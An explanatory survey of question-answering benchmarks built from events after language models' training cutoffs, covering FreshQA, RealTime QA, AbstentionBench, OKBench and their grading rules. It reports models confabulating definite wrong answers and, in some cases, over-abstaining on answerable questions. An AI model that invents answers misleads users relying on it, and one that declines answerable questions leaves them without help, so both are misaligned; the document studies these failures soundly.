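# Benchmarks built from events after a language model's training: what they show about knowing and admitting ignorance

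## Why later events can test whether a model knows its limits

A large language model answers factual questions from its parameters, the billions of numbers its developer sets by training it on an enormous body of text. The model has had no chance to learn about events after its training cutoff, the date when that text ends. Researchers ask a model without web access about later events and check whether it replies that it does not know or gives an answer anyway. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model, because an invented answer reads just as smoothly as a true one.

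### The trouble with ordinary trivia

A wrong answer scores zero whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that names the wrong band may never have learned the fact, perhaps because its training text hardly mentioned it. Or it may have learned the fact but fail to recall it from this wording, since a model can state where Oasis first played and still fail when asked who first played at the Boardwalk.

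Calderon and colleagues tried to separate the two cases, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the answer and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable replies to either task were right. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, in two wordings and in both directions, and counted it as known only if the model passed all four. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly.

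Most errors by strong models on well-documented subjects therefore probably come from failing to recall facts they have stored. Wikipedia is a favourable case because developers almost certainly train on it, and models will lack more of the facts in more obscure fields. Completing the passage correctly shows that a model has stored the fact, but failing doesn't show that the fact is missing, because the task may have failed to elicit it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

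This makes ordinary trivia an unreliable test of whether a model admits ignorance. "I don't know" is the right reply to the Oasis question if the model lacks the fact. But if the model has the fact and could have recalled it with a little more reasoning, the same reply is over-abstention, because the model declined a question it could have answered correctly. To judge the reply, an experimenter first needs questions whose answers the model really lacks.

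### What a training cutoff rules out

Events after a model's training can supply questions whose answers it never learned. On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a New York hotel. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about the victim's name among its 1,713 questions drawn from the news. The training data of Claude Opus 3, an older Anthropic model, ran up to August 2023, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, so it could not include a report of the killing. The wording of the question doesn't give the name away either. If the model doesn't name Thompson, the reason can't be that it failed to recall an answer from its training data.

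A question about an event after a model's training is a known unknown to the experimenter, who has good reason to believe that the model cannot answer it from memory. The experimenter still has to find out whether the model in any sense registers the gap. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) complains that time-sensitive question sets routinely treat "after the cutoff" and "the model doesn't know" as the same thing.

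The argument also depends on knowing when a model's training data ends. Developers publish a stated cutoff, which is 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Models overview*). Stated cutoffs can be wrong. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) found in *FreshLLMs* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had been exposed to material from after their stated cutoffs.

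Even a correct cutoff date doesn't sharply separate what a model knows from what it doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Fable 5.1, both fall in June 2026. For the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's pages put the reliable knowledge cutoff at February 2025 and the training data cutoff at July 2025. The gap likely arises because people keep writing about an event for months, so the training data contains less about the last events before the cutoff. A question about May 2025 would be a poor test of whether Haiku 4.5 admits ignorance, because the model may or may not have learned the answer. Questions about events well away from the cutoff are better for such tests.

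A question about a later event is a good test only if its answer was unpredictable. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft questions from news articles. Some drafts were useless, such as one about the 2021 date of Cinco de Mayo, which falls on 5 May every year. The team checked about 8,400 drafts by hand and kept those that nobody could have answered accurately before the news reported the answer. The date of the actor Adan Canto's death, 8 January 2024, meets that standard because someone guessing would have hundreds of days to choose from.

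Some questions prompted by the news are not about anything new. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collects questions from weekly news quizzes and cites one that mentions Microsoft's retirement of Internet Explorer, then asks what year the browser debuted. A model trained before the retirement can answer it. Here, a fresh question is one whose correct answer first existed or changed after the tested model's training cutoff.

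The last requirement is that the model answers closed-book, from its parameters alone. In open-book answering, it can also use retrieved documents or a web search, so it can read about later events. Switching off the search tool may not be enough, because the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places ahead of a conversation, can also describe later events. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a notice in Anthropic's system prompt stating that the company suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, and that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". With that prompt in place, Claude would answer questions about those events correctly from the notice, so its answers would not show what its parameters contain.

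### Abstention, confabulation and calibration

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer for lack of knowledge. Many papers call it refusal, which also covers turning down harmful requests. A model confabulates when it lacks the knowledge and invents a definite, wrong answer. This is more familiar as "hallucination", but Kazei objects that the word implies a false perception, whereas the model reconstructs something from patterns without detecting that the result is wrong.

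Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, links the two. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent of them are correct. If asked an unguessable question about a later event, such a model would have close to zero confidence in any specific answer, so it should abstain.

A system that scores well on factual questions may still fail to admit when it doesn't know an answer. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, divided each system's errors into specific wrong answers and abstentions. Specific wrong answers made up 93.9 per cent of the most accurate system's errors, against 62.7 per cent of the least accurate system's. The most accurate system still gave the fewest specific wrong answers, because it made fewer errors overall. But it rarely abstained when it lacked the answer, and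 questions about events after a model's training are designed so that the model lacks the answer.

### New events, changed answers and false premises

A new-event question asks about something that happened after training ended, as the New York shooting did for Claude Opus 3. A changed-answer question had a correct answer when training ended, but a different answer has since replaced it. For example, Vu and colleagues ask which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, the German game of the year award. When they wrote, the answer was Dorfromantik. Sky Team and Bomb Busters won next (BoardGameWire, *JinxO wins 2026 Spiel des Jahres*, 2026), and in July 2026 the jury chose a word-association game, listed as Dito! (JinxO) by Spiel des Jahres (2026). For Claude Fable 5.2, whose stated cutoff is June 2026, Bomb Busters is the old answer and Dito! is the new one.

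The possible responses differ somewhat between the two.

| Response | New event: the victim of the New York shooting (training data end in August 2023) | Changed answer: the latest Spiel des Jahres winner, asked in December 2026 (training data end in June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from knowledge | Brian Thompson; the fact must have reached the model after all | Dito!; the same conclusion follows |
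| Lucky guess | Brian Thompson, by a nearly impossible accident | Dito!, picked from the finalists |
| Outdated answer | None exists | Bomb Busters |
| Confabulation | Some other name | A game that has never won |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | "I don't know who won most recently; Bomb Busters won in 2025" |

A model without search should abstain in both cases. A correct answer to a truly fresh question can only be a lucky guess, but it reads the same as an answer the model knew. The chance of a lucky guess depends on the question. The games magazine spielbox published the three finalists before the 2026 ceremony, so a model that had learned this list could pick one at random and be right one time in three. A model naming people at random would almost never produce Brian Thompson. A calibrated reply to the games question might list the finalists without picking a winner.

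An outdated answer differs in origin from a confabulation because the model repeats something it learned that was once true, but wrongly presents it as current. Unless the prompt includes today's date, a model cannot tell whether the July ceremony has taken place, though it could still allow for the possibility because the award is annual. An old answer can also become correct again. Vu and colleagues point out that *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series when they wrote, and that it had also won in 2020, so a model from 2021 might give the right answer because of the earlier win.

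A false-premise question assumes something untrue. For example, Vu and colleagues ask in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, though his vaccination status kept him out of the tournament. They give a model credit only if it points out the error, so "I don't know" gets no credit. To point out the error, the model must know what happened in Melbourne in January 2022, which any current model's training data cover. For a model whose data ended in 2021, the question would be a known unknown, and one could ask at most that it decline to name a round.

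A benchmark that pooled false-premise questions with questions about recent events would therefore mix a test of how a model responds when it has the relevant knowledge with a test of how it responds when it doesn't. AbstentionBench, a collection from researchers at Meta, puts the two kinds of question in separate categories. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) lists six categories in the collection: "False Premise", "Stale", questions with no known answer, subjective questions and two kinds of underspecified questions.

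### Earlier dated sets, and why a fixed set goes stale

Early question sets with dates attached were not designed to test abstention. Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, built TimeQA, which has two versions of 20,000 questions each on facts that change over time, such as the team LeBron James played for in 2007. The model gets a Wikipedia article to read, so the set tests reasoning about dates and has little to do with missing knowledge. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, had crowdworkers record how the answers to questions from existing sets had changed, using Wikipedia as of February 2021 for reference. Liška, Kočiský and colleagues (2022), in *StreamingQA*, came closest to the present method. They trained a model on news up to the end of 2019, so they knew what it lacked, and then asked it about the news of 2020. But they scored responses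 by overlap with the correct answer, so an admission of ignorance earned nothing.

All of these sets are fixed, while newer models are trained on later data. StreamingQA ends in 2020, before the cutoff of any current model. The question about the New York shooting was fresh for Claude Opus 3 but is not for Claude Fable 5, whose training data run to January 2026. Whether a question is fresh depends on the model, and each new release leaves fewer fresh questions. Publishing a set adds to the problem because it puts the questions and answers together on the web, where they can end up in later training data.

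Another problem with changed-answer questions is that the answer key goes out of date. Zhang and Choi found that up to 30 per cent of the questions in existing sets had answers that change over time, and a large share of those answers had lasted only about a year. A key from February 2021 would soon mark up-to-date replies wrong and outdated ones right. Benchmark makers can keep the questions and revise the answers, as Vu and colleagues do with FreshQA, or replace the questions every week, as Kasai and colleagues do with RealTime QA.

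## FreshQA: fixed questions whose answers are updated

FreshQA consists of 600 questions whose answers its makers revise as the world changes. Vu and colleagues, most of them at Google, released it in 2023 to test how accurately language models answer questions about the current world. In 2025 researchers at Meta turned it into a test of abstention by comparing old versions of the answer key. Answering "I don't know" got no credit under the original grading rules but can get full credit under the later ones.

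### The 600 questions

Vu and colleagues wrote questions that a person might type into a search engine, and had other language-technology researchers and freelancers write more. The freelancers earned two dollars a question. All the writers worked from examples of four classes of question.

| Class | How often the answer changes | Example | Answer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | Almost never | What breed of dog was Queen Elizabeth II famous for keeping? | Pembroke Welsh Corgi |
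| Slow-changing | Over several years | How many vehicle models does Tesla offer? | Five |
| Fast-changing | Within a year or less | What is Brad Pitt's most recent film as an actor? | *Babylon* |
| False-premise | Does not apply | What did Donald Trump's first tweet of 2022 say, after Elon Musk lifted his ban? | He did not tweet in 2022 |

The test set has 500 questions, 125 from each class. Vu and colleagues put aside another 100, 25 from each class, as a development set for later research. Each class includes one-hop questions, which take one step, and multi-hop questions, which take several. "Who is the CEO of Twitter" is a one-hop question because it names everything the model needs. A question about the height of the world's tallest building is multi-hop because the model must first work out which building that is.

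The question writers recorded a source for every answer and the year in which the answer last changed. The team then checked each question by hand, added other acceptable answers, such as variants of a name, and set a date for the question's next review. To keep the updating manageable, they dropped questions whose answers would probably change more than once a week. A carefully worded question can still cover a volatile subject. One question is whether Tesla's share price is above $200, and the answer changes far less often than the price itself.

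The four classes describe how often an answer changes, so a question's class doesn't show whether its answer has changed since a particular model's training data ended. For example, Vu and colleagues apply the label "never-changing" to a question about whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is in the public domain in the United States. The novel entered the public domain there in 2023, so the answer had changed for a model whose training data ended in 2021, although the model could have worked out the date from copyright law. A fast-changing answer may have stayed the same since the model's cutoff.

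### Keeping the answers current

Vu and colleagues promise on their project page an update "weekly or upon request" and ask users to report errors by email or in a comment on the answer spreadsheet. Each update is a new, dated spreadsheet, and the page keeps links to the old ones.

An update can also move a question to another class. Vu and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse. He was unmarried when they wrote, so the question had a false premise, but it would become fast-changing if he married again. The percentages in their paper fit 126 never-changing and 124 false-premise questions instead of 125 of each, so at least one question had probably moved before they published any results.

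Updates stayed fairly close to weekly for more than a year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, copied the project page in May 2025. The copy lists 54 versions from 26 February 2024 to 6 May 2025, or one every eight days on average, with the next due on 13 May. The longest gap between versions was nearly seven weeks, from 18 December 2024 to 3 February 2025.

There is little evidence of later versions. Wizwand's *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a "FreshQA 2025/11/24". That date was a Monday, like the dates of most earlier updates, so the listing probably refers to a real version. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) uses 49 fast-changing questions from FreshQA, none of which refers to a year after 2025.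 Updates may therefore have slowed or stopped, and anyone who uses the set now should check the date of the answer key first.

Vu and colleagues acknowledge that answers can go stale between updates. Until the next update, a stale answer key counts outdated replies as correct, just as a fixed key does. Review dates help with scheduled events such as awards, but not with unscheduled ones such as deaths and resignations.

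Hu and colleagues examined the failures of leading models with search on FreshQA and two similar sets, and found that some were errors in the answer keys. In 76 per cent of these errors, the true answer had changed since the key was last right, and in another 10 per cent the source page no longer supported the answer. Jiang et al. (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, also found outdated answers for a considerable portion of the questions in five popular factuality benchmarks.

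Hu and colleagues kept their FreshQA answers stable by telling each model to answer as of a given year, which was 2025 for 33 of the 49 questions. Later events can't change the right answer to such a question, but the question is no longer fresh for a model that has learned about that year. GPT-5.4, whose stated cutoff is 31 August 2025, got 34 of the 49 right without search at high reasoning effort. It got 22 without the high-effort setting, though its parameters were the same. The 12 additional correct answers must have come from better recall, inference or luck, much as reasoning helped models recall stored facts in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues. A question labelled "fast-changing" is therefore not necessarily a known unknown.

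### Relaxed and Strict grading

Vu and colleagues grade every response in two ways. Relaxed grading requires the main answer to be correct and allows mistakes in the surrounding detail that don't affect it. Strict grading gives no credit to a response that contains any false or outdated claim. Asked who won the biggest single-tournament payday in tennis history, one model correctly named Novak Djokovic but wrongly added that he had won it at the 2021 Australian Open, so its response passed under Relaxed grading but failed under Strict.

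Graders can apply these rules consistently. Two of the researchers independently graded 100 responses and agreed on 99 per cent of them under Relaxed and 96 per cent under Strict. Their automatic judge, FreshEval, is a language model that uses worked examples to grade responses. It agreed with the human graders about 96 per cent of the time in both modes.

Both grading modes give credit only when a response states a confident, definite answer or makes one obvious, so "I don't know" scores zero, as does an invented name. The rule also applies to false-premise questions. One asks how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison, though she had already left it in 2022. A model replied that it had no information to suggest she was in a Russian prison, and Vu and colleagues gave it no credit in either mode. That reply would have been honest and accurate for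 a model whose knowledge stopped in September 2021, because Russian officials detained Griner only in February 2022.

Strict grading also penalises many answers that say what date their information is from. One model replied that, as of its cutoff in September 2021, the United Nations had 193 members. The number was still right in 2023, but the answer failed under Strict because a reader couldn't tell whether it was current. Another reply opened the same way and named Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals. It passed because no later event could change who was first.

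These rules suit a test of factual accuracy, because a model that declines hasn't given the current answer. But they don't measure whether a closed-book model admits ignorance, which is often the best it can do.

### Closed-book results from April 2023

On 26 April 2023, Vu and colleagues tested models without search, all now obsolete, that ranged from 770 million to 540 billion parameters. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.8 to 32.0 per cent under Strict and from 0.8 to 46.4 per cent under Relaxed. Larger models were not reliably better on fast-changing questions, as one would expect when the answer is missing from the training data.

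| Accuracy under Strict (per cent) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 58.7 | 64.3 |
| Slow-changing | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Fast-changing | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| False-premise | 25.8 | 33.9 |
| All questions | 26.0 | 28.6 |

GPT-4 did worse on slow-changing questions than on fast-changing ones, and much worse than the older GPT-3.5 on the slow-changing ones. A likely reason is that GPT-4 often began an answer with a warning about its September 2021 cutoff, and Strict grading rejects such an answer unless the fact obviously can't have changed. GPT-4's overall accuracy was 28.6 per cent under Strict grading and 46.4 per cent under Relaxed grading.

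GPT-4 and ChatGPT differed most in how often they declined to answer, which the accuracy scores don't show. On the fast-changing questions, GPT-4 declined 60 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 16 per cent. Of the 125 questions in that class, GPT-4 abstained on about 75 and answered 15 correctly under Strict. Its remaining 35 or so responses were outdated, invented, or right but flawed in some detail. ChatGPT abstained on only about 20. Vu and colleagues report that GPT-4 was generally the most accurate model on these questions and never exceeded 15 per cent, so most of ChatGPT's other 105 or so responses were probably wrong or outdated. A ChatGPT user would have received far more false answers, yet FreshQA gave GPT-4 no credit for abstaining. Both models had access to the current date, so the date alone can't explain why GPT-4 abstained so much more often.

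### Is an outdated answer a hallucination?

Outdated answers and confabulations both score zero on FreshQA, but some researchers would call only the confabulations hallucinations. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines factuality as agreement with the facts of the world, and hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in its prompt. In the paper's example, someone asks a model with a September 2023 cutoff about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names the Tokyo Games of 2021. By the end of 2024 that answer was factually wrong, because Paris had hosted the Games that summer. But it matched what the model had learned, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. An answer of "Cape Town", which has never hosted the Games, would count as a hallucination.

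By this definition FreshQA is a factuality test, because its graders compare responses with current facts, whatever each model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues also hold that a test of hallucination should score abstention, which FreshQA's original rules don't do. They argue that the two failings need different remedies, since retrieved documents can supply a missing fact, while abstaining only prevents an invention. Because training data differ from model to model, their own test of missing knowledge uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong.

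The distinction helps separate outdated answers from confabulations, but it understates the error in the Tokyo answer. Text from before September 2023 would have included the plan for Paris to host the next Games in the summer of 2024. If the prompt also gave the current date as December 2024, the model had enough information to avoid calling Tokyo the latest host.

### How AbstentionBench reuses the old answer keys

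Because the old spreadsheets remain available, anyone can compare two of them to see which answers changed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including FreshQA, and labels every question by whether the model should answer or abstain. For FreshQA, it compares the versions of 28 October and 18 December 2024. The model should abstain on questions whose answers changed between those versions and answer the rest. Kirichenko and colleagues chose dates on either side of the latest training cutoff among the models they tested.

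On FreshQA, models that answered more accurately tended to abstain less often on questions where they should have abstained. On a set of school maths problems with missing information, more accurate models abstained more often. A general readiness to answer could explain the FreshQA pattern, since it gains points on the unchanged questions and loses them on the changed ones. The pattern therefore does not show that models with more knowledge are less aware of its limits.

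Results for newer models suggest that this happens. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for training models to abstain, and compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way with three commercial models. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) lists their scores. The percentages all fit a sample of 100 questions, 56 labelled "abstain" and 44 labelled "answer", so one can calculate the counts from them.

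| Model | Abstained on the 56 "abstain" questions | Abstained on the 44 "answer" questions | Correct on the 44 "answer" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 (73.2%) | 12 | 28 (63.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR | 40 (71.4%) | 21 | 23 (52.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 (35.7%) | 6 | 31 (70.5%) |
| Gemini 3 | 11 (19.6%) | 0 | 36 (81.8%) |

Gemini 3 was the most accurate and abstained least, which matches the earlier finding. It also never abstained on an "answer" question, whereas the Llama model did so 21 times and usually lost the point. Part of the link between accuracy and poor abstention therefore comes from the scoring.

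A model judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, classifies responses as abstentions or answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. Larger judges did little better, with GPT-4o reaching 89 per cent. The researchers labelled 300 responses from their general datasets and used half to refine the judge and half to test it, so the test included only a few FreshQA responses.

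The judge's instructions also include the label for whether the model should have abstained. The judge is told that this label may be wrong, but it could still bias borderline verdicts towards agreement and make models look better than they are.

AbstentionBench's best-known finding is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Kirichenko and colleagues calculated this by comparing two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across all the datasets. Many of those datasets involve missing context or false premises and don't involve recent events, so the average doesn't describe FreshQA.

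### Do the labels mark what a model doesn't know?

The two FreshQA versions are 51 days apart, so the "abstain" label covers only questions whose answers changed in that period, which began in October 2024. Most models in the study had much earlier cutoffs. In a separate experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt that told models their last update was in December 2023. A model with that cutoff would also lack changes from the ten months before the period began, but AbstentionBench labels those questions as answerable.

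The question about the latest Spiel des Jahres winner shows the effect. *Dorfromantik* won in 2023 and *Sky Team* in 2024, well before 28 October. Because *Sky Team* was the correct answer in both versions, the label is "answer", even though a model with data up to December 2023 couldn't know it had won. The table shows how the rules treat the replies such a model might give in December 2024.

| Reply | FreshQA, Relaxed and Strict | AbstentionBench |
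|---|---|---|
| "Sky Team" (a lucky guess) | Correct | Correct |
| "Dorfromantik" | Wrong | Wrong answer, but no failure to abstain |
| "I don't know" | No credit | Over-abstention |
| "Dorfromantik won in 2023, but there may be a later winner" | No credit | Over-abstention |

The last of the four replies is the best for a model in this position because it gives the user a true statement and a warning. AbstentionBench counts it as an error because the judge is instructed to treat an approximate answer with a notice about the cutoff as an abstention. A model that answers "Dorfromantik" without a caveat clearly fails to admit what it doesn't know, but its answer doesn't affect the abstention score on changed questions.

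For newer models, the labels have the opposite problem. A model trained on text from 2025 may well have learned the answers that changed in late 2024, but if it gives the current answer, AbstentionBench records a failure to abstain. To avoid this, Kirichenko and colleagues tell users to pick one FreshQA version from before their model's cutoff and one from after it. But the implementation of AbstentionBench in Inspect Evals, a collection from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still uses the two 2024 versions by default.

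This is relevant to the scores in *TIAR* because the three commercial models all appeared in the second half of 2025. If Pan and colleagues used the default versions, Gemini 3's low abstention rate could partly reflect correct, up-to-date knowledge. It is also hard to explain the 56 "abstain" questions out of 100 by real changes over seven weeks, since most FreshQA answers change only over years or not at all. Pan and colleagues may have deliberately balanced the two labels in the sample, compared versions more than seven weeks apart, or counted reworded answers as changed.

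Choosing the right versions for each model would fix the dates, but a closed-book model still couldn't identify which facts had changed after its cutoff. For example, FreshQA's slow-changing questions include one on the number of vehicle models Tesla offers and one on the largest deficit a team has overcome to win an NFL game. If Tesla added a vehicle after the cutoff and the NFL record stood, the correct response under the labels would be to abstain on the Tesla question and answer the NFL question plainly, but the model couldn't learn from its training data that only the Tesla answer had changed.

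A model can estimate the chance that an answer still holds. If a fact changes at random, on average once every *T* years, the probability that it is still true after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*T*). After one year, a fact that changes every four years on average has a 78 per cent chance of still being true, while one that changes every year on average has a 37 per cent chance. A well-calibrated model would give the first answer with a brief warning and offer the second only as the latest it knows of. A label that allows only "answer" or "abstain" can't reward that difference.

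The labels also make a model's score depend on how much time passes between the two versions. Suppose a model adds a warning to its reply to each of 100 fast-changing questions, and 30 of the correct answers change between the versions. The model abstains on every question where it should, but only 30 per cent of its abstentions count as justified. If the versions were further apart and 70 answers had changed, 70 per cent of the same abstentions would count as justified.

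For many FreshQA questions, the most helpful closed-book reply is the last known answer with its date. Strict grading credits that reply only when the fact obviously can't have changed, and AbstentionBench credits it only when the answer did change between the two versions. A fairer grader would check whether the answer was right on the date the model gave, and whether the model's warning that the answer might be out of date matched the risk that it had changed.

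## New questions taken from each day's or week's news

Unlike FreshQA, which keeps its questions and revises the answers, other benchmarks replace their questions, so that each new set covers events that happened after the previous set came out. Their makers don't have to maintain an old answer key, and they can always ask about events after the newest model's training cutoff. But they need a steady supply of good questions. For RealTime QA, Kasai and colleagues took questions from journalists. Most later projects have language models write them, which takes little work but produces many questions whose answers aren't new.

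### One week of RealTime QA

Many news sites run a weekly quiz. Kasai and colleagues used the quizzes from CNN, USA Today and *The Week*, which have about ten multiple-choice questions each. Every week they found the quiz pages and extracted the questions with a script. They left out the *New York Times* and ABC Australia quizzes because of a paywall and trouble extracting the questions.

Kasai and colleagues posted a new set of about 30 questions every Saturday at 3 am GMT. They also ran each question through Google's custom search and shared the articles it found, which participants could use or ignore. Anyone could submit a system's answers until the next set appeared a week later. A system tested after that could still be compared with earlier submissions if it used only information available during the submission week. The researchers also ran six systems of their own on every set, two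 of them closed-book.

The questions were easy for people who could look things up. The researchers answered 300 of them using Google and got 96.7 per cent right. Some questions contained mistakes by the human quiz writers. One from July 2022 asked which head of state had just announced his resignation and expected the answer Boris Johnson, although he was head of government rather than head of state.

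### How GPT-3 scored 45 per cent without search

Kasai and colleagues tested their systems on 1,470 questions between 17 June 2022 and 2 June 2023. The closed-book systems were GPT-3, from OpenAI, and T5, an older Google model with extra training on question answering.

| Closed-book accuracy (per cent) | GPT-3 | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 44.9 | 39.1 |
| Multiple choice with "none of the above" | 34.1 | 35.3 |
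| Free text, exact match | 15.3 | 9.7 |

With four options, random guessing would score 25 per cent. GPT-3 did better partly because some questions, like the one about Internet Explorer's debut, need no recent knowledge. Kasai and colleagues examined the first four weeks and put the share of such questions at 10 to 12 per cent. In June 2022, for example, one quiz asked for the highest temperature on record in Britain. A model trained in 2021 could know the answer, because the record wasn't broken until July 2022. Kasai and colleagues kept such questions because real users ask them too, but they would be a flaw in a test of abstention.

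These questions explain only part of the score. If GPT-3 had answered all of that 12 per cent correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it would have scored 34 per cent. It probably gained the other 11 points by ruling out wrong options, since background knowledge is often enough to do that. Without options, GPT-3 gave the expected answer only 15.3 per cent of the time.

GPT-3 could not abstain on the multiple-choice questions, because the software recorded whichever option was the most probable continuation of the prompt. In free text the model could have written that it didn't know, but exact matching gives that reply no credit. When asked which country's government had just declared the country "bankrupt", GPT-3 gave what looks like a confabulation, answering Greece instead of Sri Lanka. Its answer about the resignation was outdated. It named Shinzo Abe, who had announced his in 2020.

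The version with "none of the above" does not test abstention, although it resembles such a test. Kasai and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen option with that phrase, so it is correct only when it has replaced the right answer. Choosing it means rejecting the other three options as wrong, and a model that doesn't know the answer has no basis for doing that.

Kasai and colleagues also tried adding the date of the question to GPT-3's prompt. This lowered its multiple-choice accuracy over the first six weeks from 45.8 to 39.7 per cent. They suggest this may be because such dates rarely appeared in its training data. The model had to pick an option, so the result doesn't show whether the date would have made it abstain more often.

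### Extending the quizzes to September 2024

Kasai and colleagues meant to continue RealTime QA every week, but its data end on 12 January 2024, according to *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Glockner and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models could answer the old quizzes from memory. They chose GPT-4 Turbo, whose stated cutoff was December 2023, so RealTime QA had only about two weeks of questions from after the cutoff. To get more, they used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to collect 660 questions that the same three sites had published between 18 January and 13 September 2024. They added these to 1,548 four-option questions from the original data.

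Without any documents, GPT-4 Turbo answered the older questions much better than the recent ones. Its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, about nine months before its stated cutoff. Many of the quiz questions that were new to GPT-3 in 2022 were therefore no longer new to GPT-4 Turbo. It still scored above 25 per cent on news from after the cutoff, which Glockner and colleagues attribute to the model using common sense to rule out options.

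Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that harder quizzes may explain part of the fall in accuracy, because each period had different questions. They still think missing knowledge is the main cause, since accuracy declined over time for every model they tested.

### Choosing the news

Journalists write only a few dozen suitable quiz questions a week. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBENCH*, instead used a program that anyone can run on any day to turn the latest news into about 2,000 questions. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LIVENEWSBENCH*, also automated question writing, but aimed for fewer, harder questions. Both teams mainly wanted to test how well models use retrieved articles or web search.

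OKBench collects every article published in the past 24 hours by 29 outlets, from Reuters and the BBC to *GQ* and *PC Gamer*. LiveNewsBench starts with event summaries from Wikipedia's archive of current events and has GPT-4.1 turn each one into a search query. The search covers articles published by about 100 approved outlets from three days before the event to eleven days after it. GPT-4.1 then removes unrelated articles, leaving an average of 5.3 per event.

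A recent article can still contain old facts. An August story about an athlete's return may mention his operation in March, which a model trained up to June could have learned about. Publication dates can also be unreliable. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which generates forecasting questions from the news, rejects online search engines as a source and uses monthly snapshots from the Common Crawl news archive, which have accurate dates.

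*LiveSearchBench* (2025) draws its questions from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, instead of from articles. Its pipeline compares two copies of the database and writes questions about the differences. Comparing the May and August 2025 copies produced a set of 300 questions. Some questions may still be about old facts, because an editor may add a fact to Wikidata years late.

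### Writing the questions

OKBench prompts GPT-4.1 to write five multiple-choice questions from each article. The prompt specifies four options of the same kind for each question, such as four hospitals or four dates, with at least one wrong option close to the right one. It also specifies that only someone with access to the article should be able to answer the questions.

GPT-4.1 often fails to meet that last requirement. A report on Pope Francis's stay in hospital has only a few new facts, so a model that must write five questions about it soon turns to background facts. One example from Li and colleagues asks for the year the Pope had part of a lung removed (1957). Another, which their human checkers rejected, asks for the birth date of the boxer George Foreman.

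*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) reduces this risk by extracting a single fact from each article and then writing a question about it. The set has 400 questions based on articles from 17 and 18 November 2025. Half are about facts specific to an article, and the other half are general questions on the same themes that don't depend on the article. The paper acknowledges that some events may still have been predictable from earlier reports.

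LiveNewsBench uses GPT-5.1 to write one question per event, with an answer that must combine facts from several articles. GPT-5.1 drafts several candidates and picks the best, or skips the event if the articles don't support a good question. One example in the prompt is how many payloads in total were on the two lunar landers that a SpaceX rocket launched in January 2025. The answer, 16, is the sum of the figures for each lander. Such questions suit a closed-book test because a model must know every one of the facts to work out the answer. Lucky guesses are still possible, and GPT-5.2 got about a fifth of the questions right without search.

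Multiple-choice options make guessing much easier, as the closed-book results for OKBench's set of 22 March 2025 show.

| Closed-book accuracy on OKBench (per cent) | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.2 | 17.8 |
| o1-mini | 32.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.6 | 2.8 |

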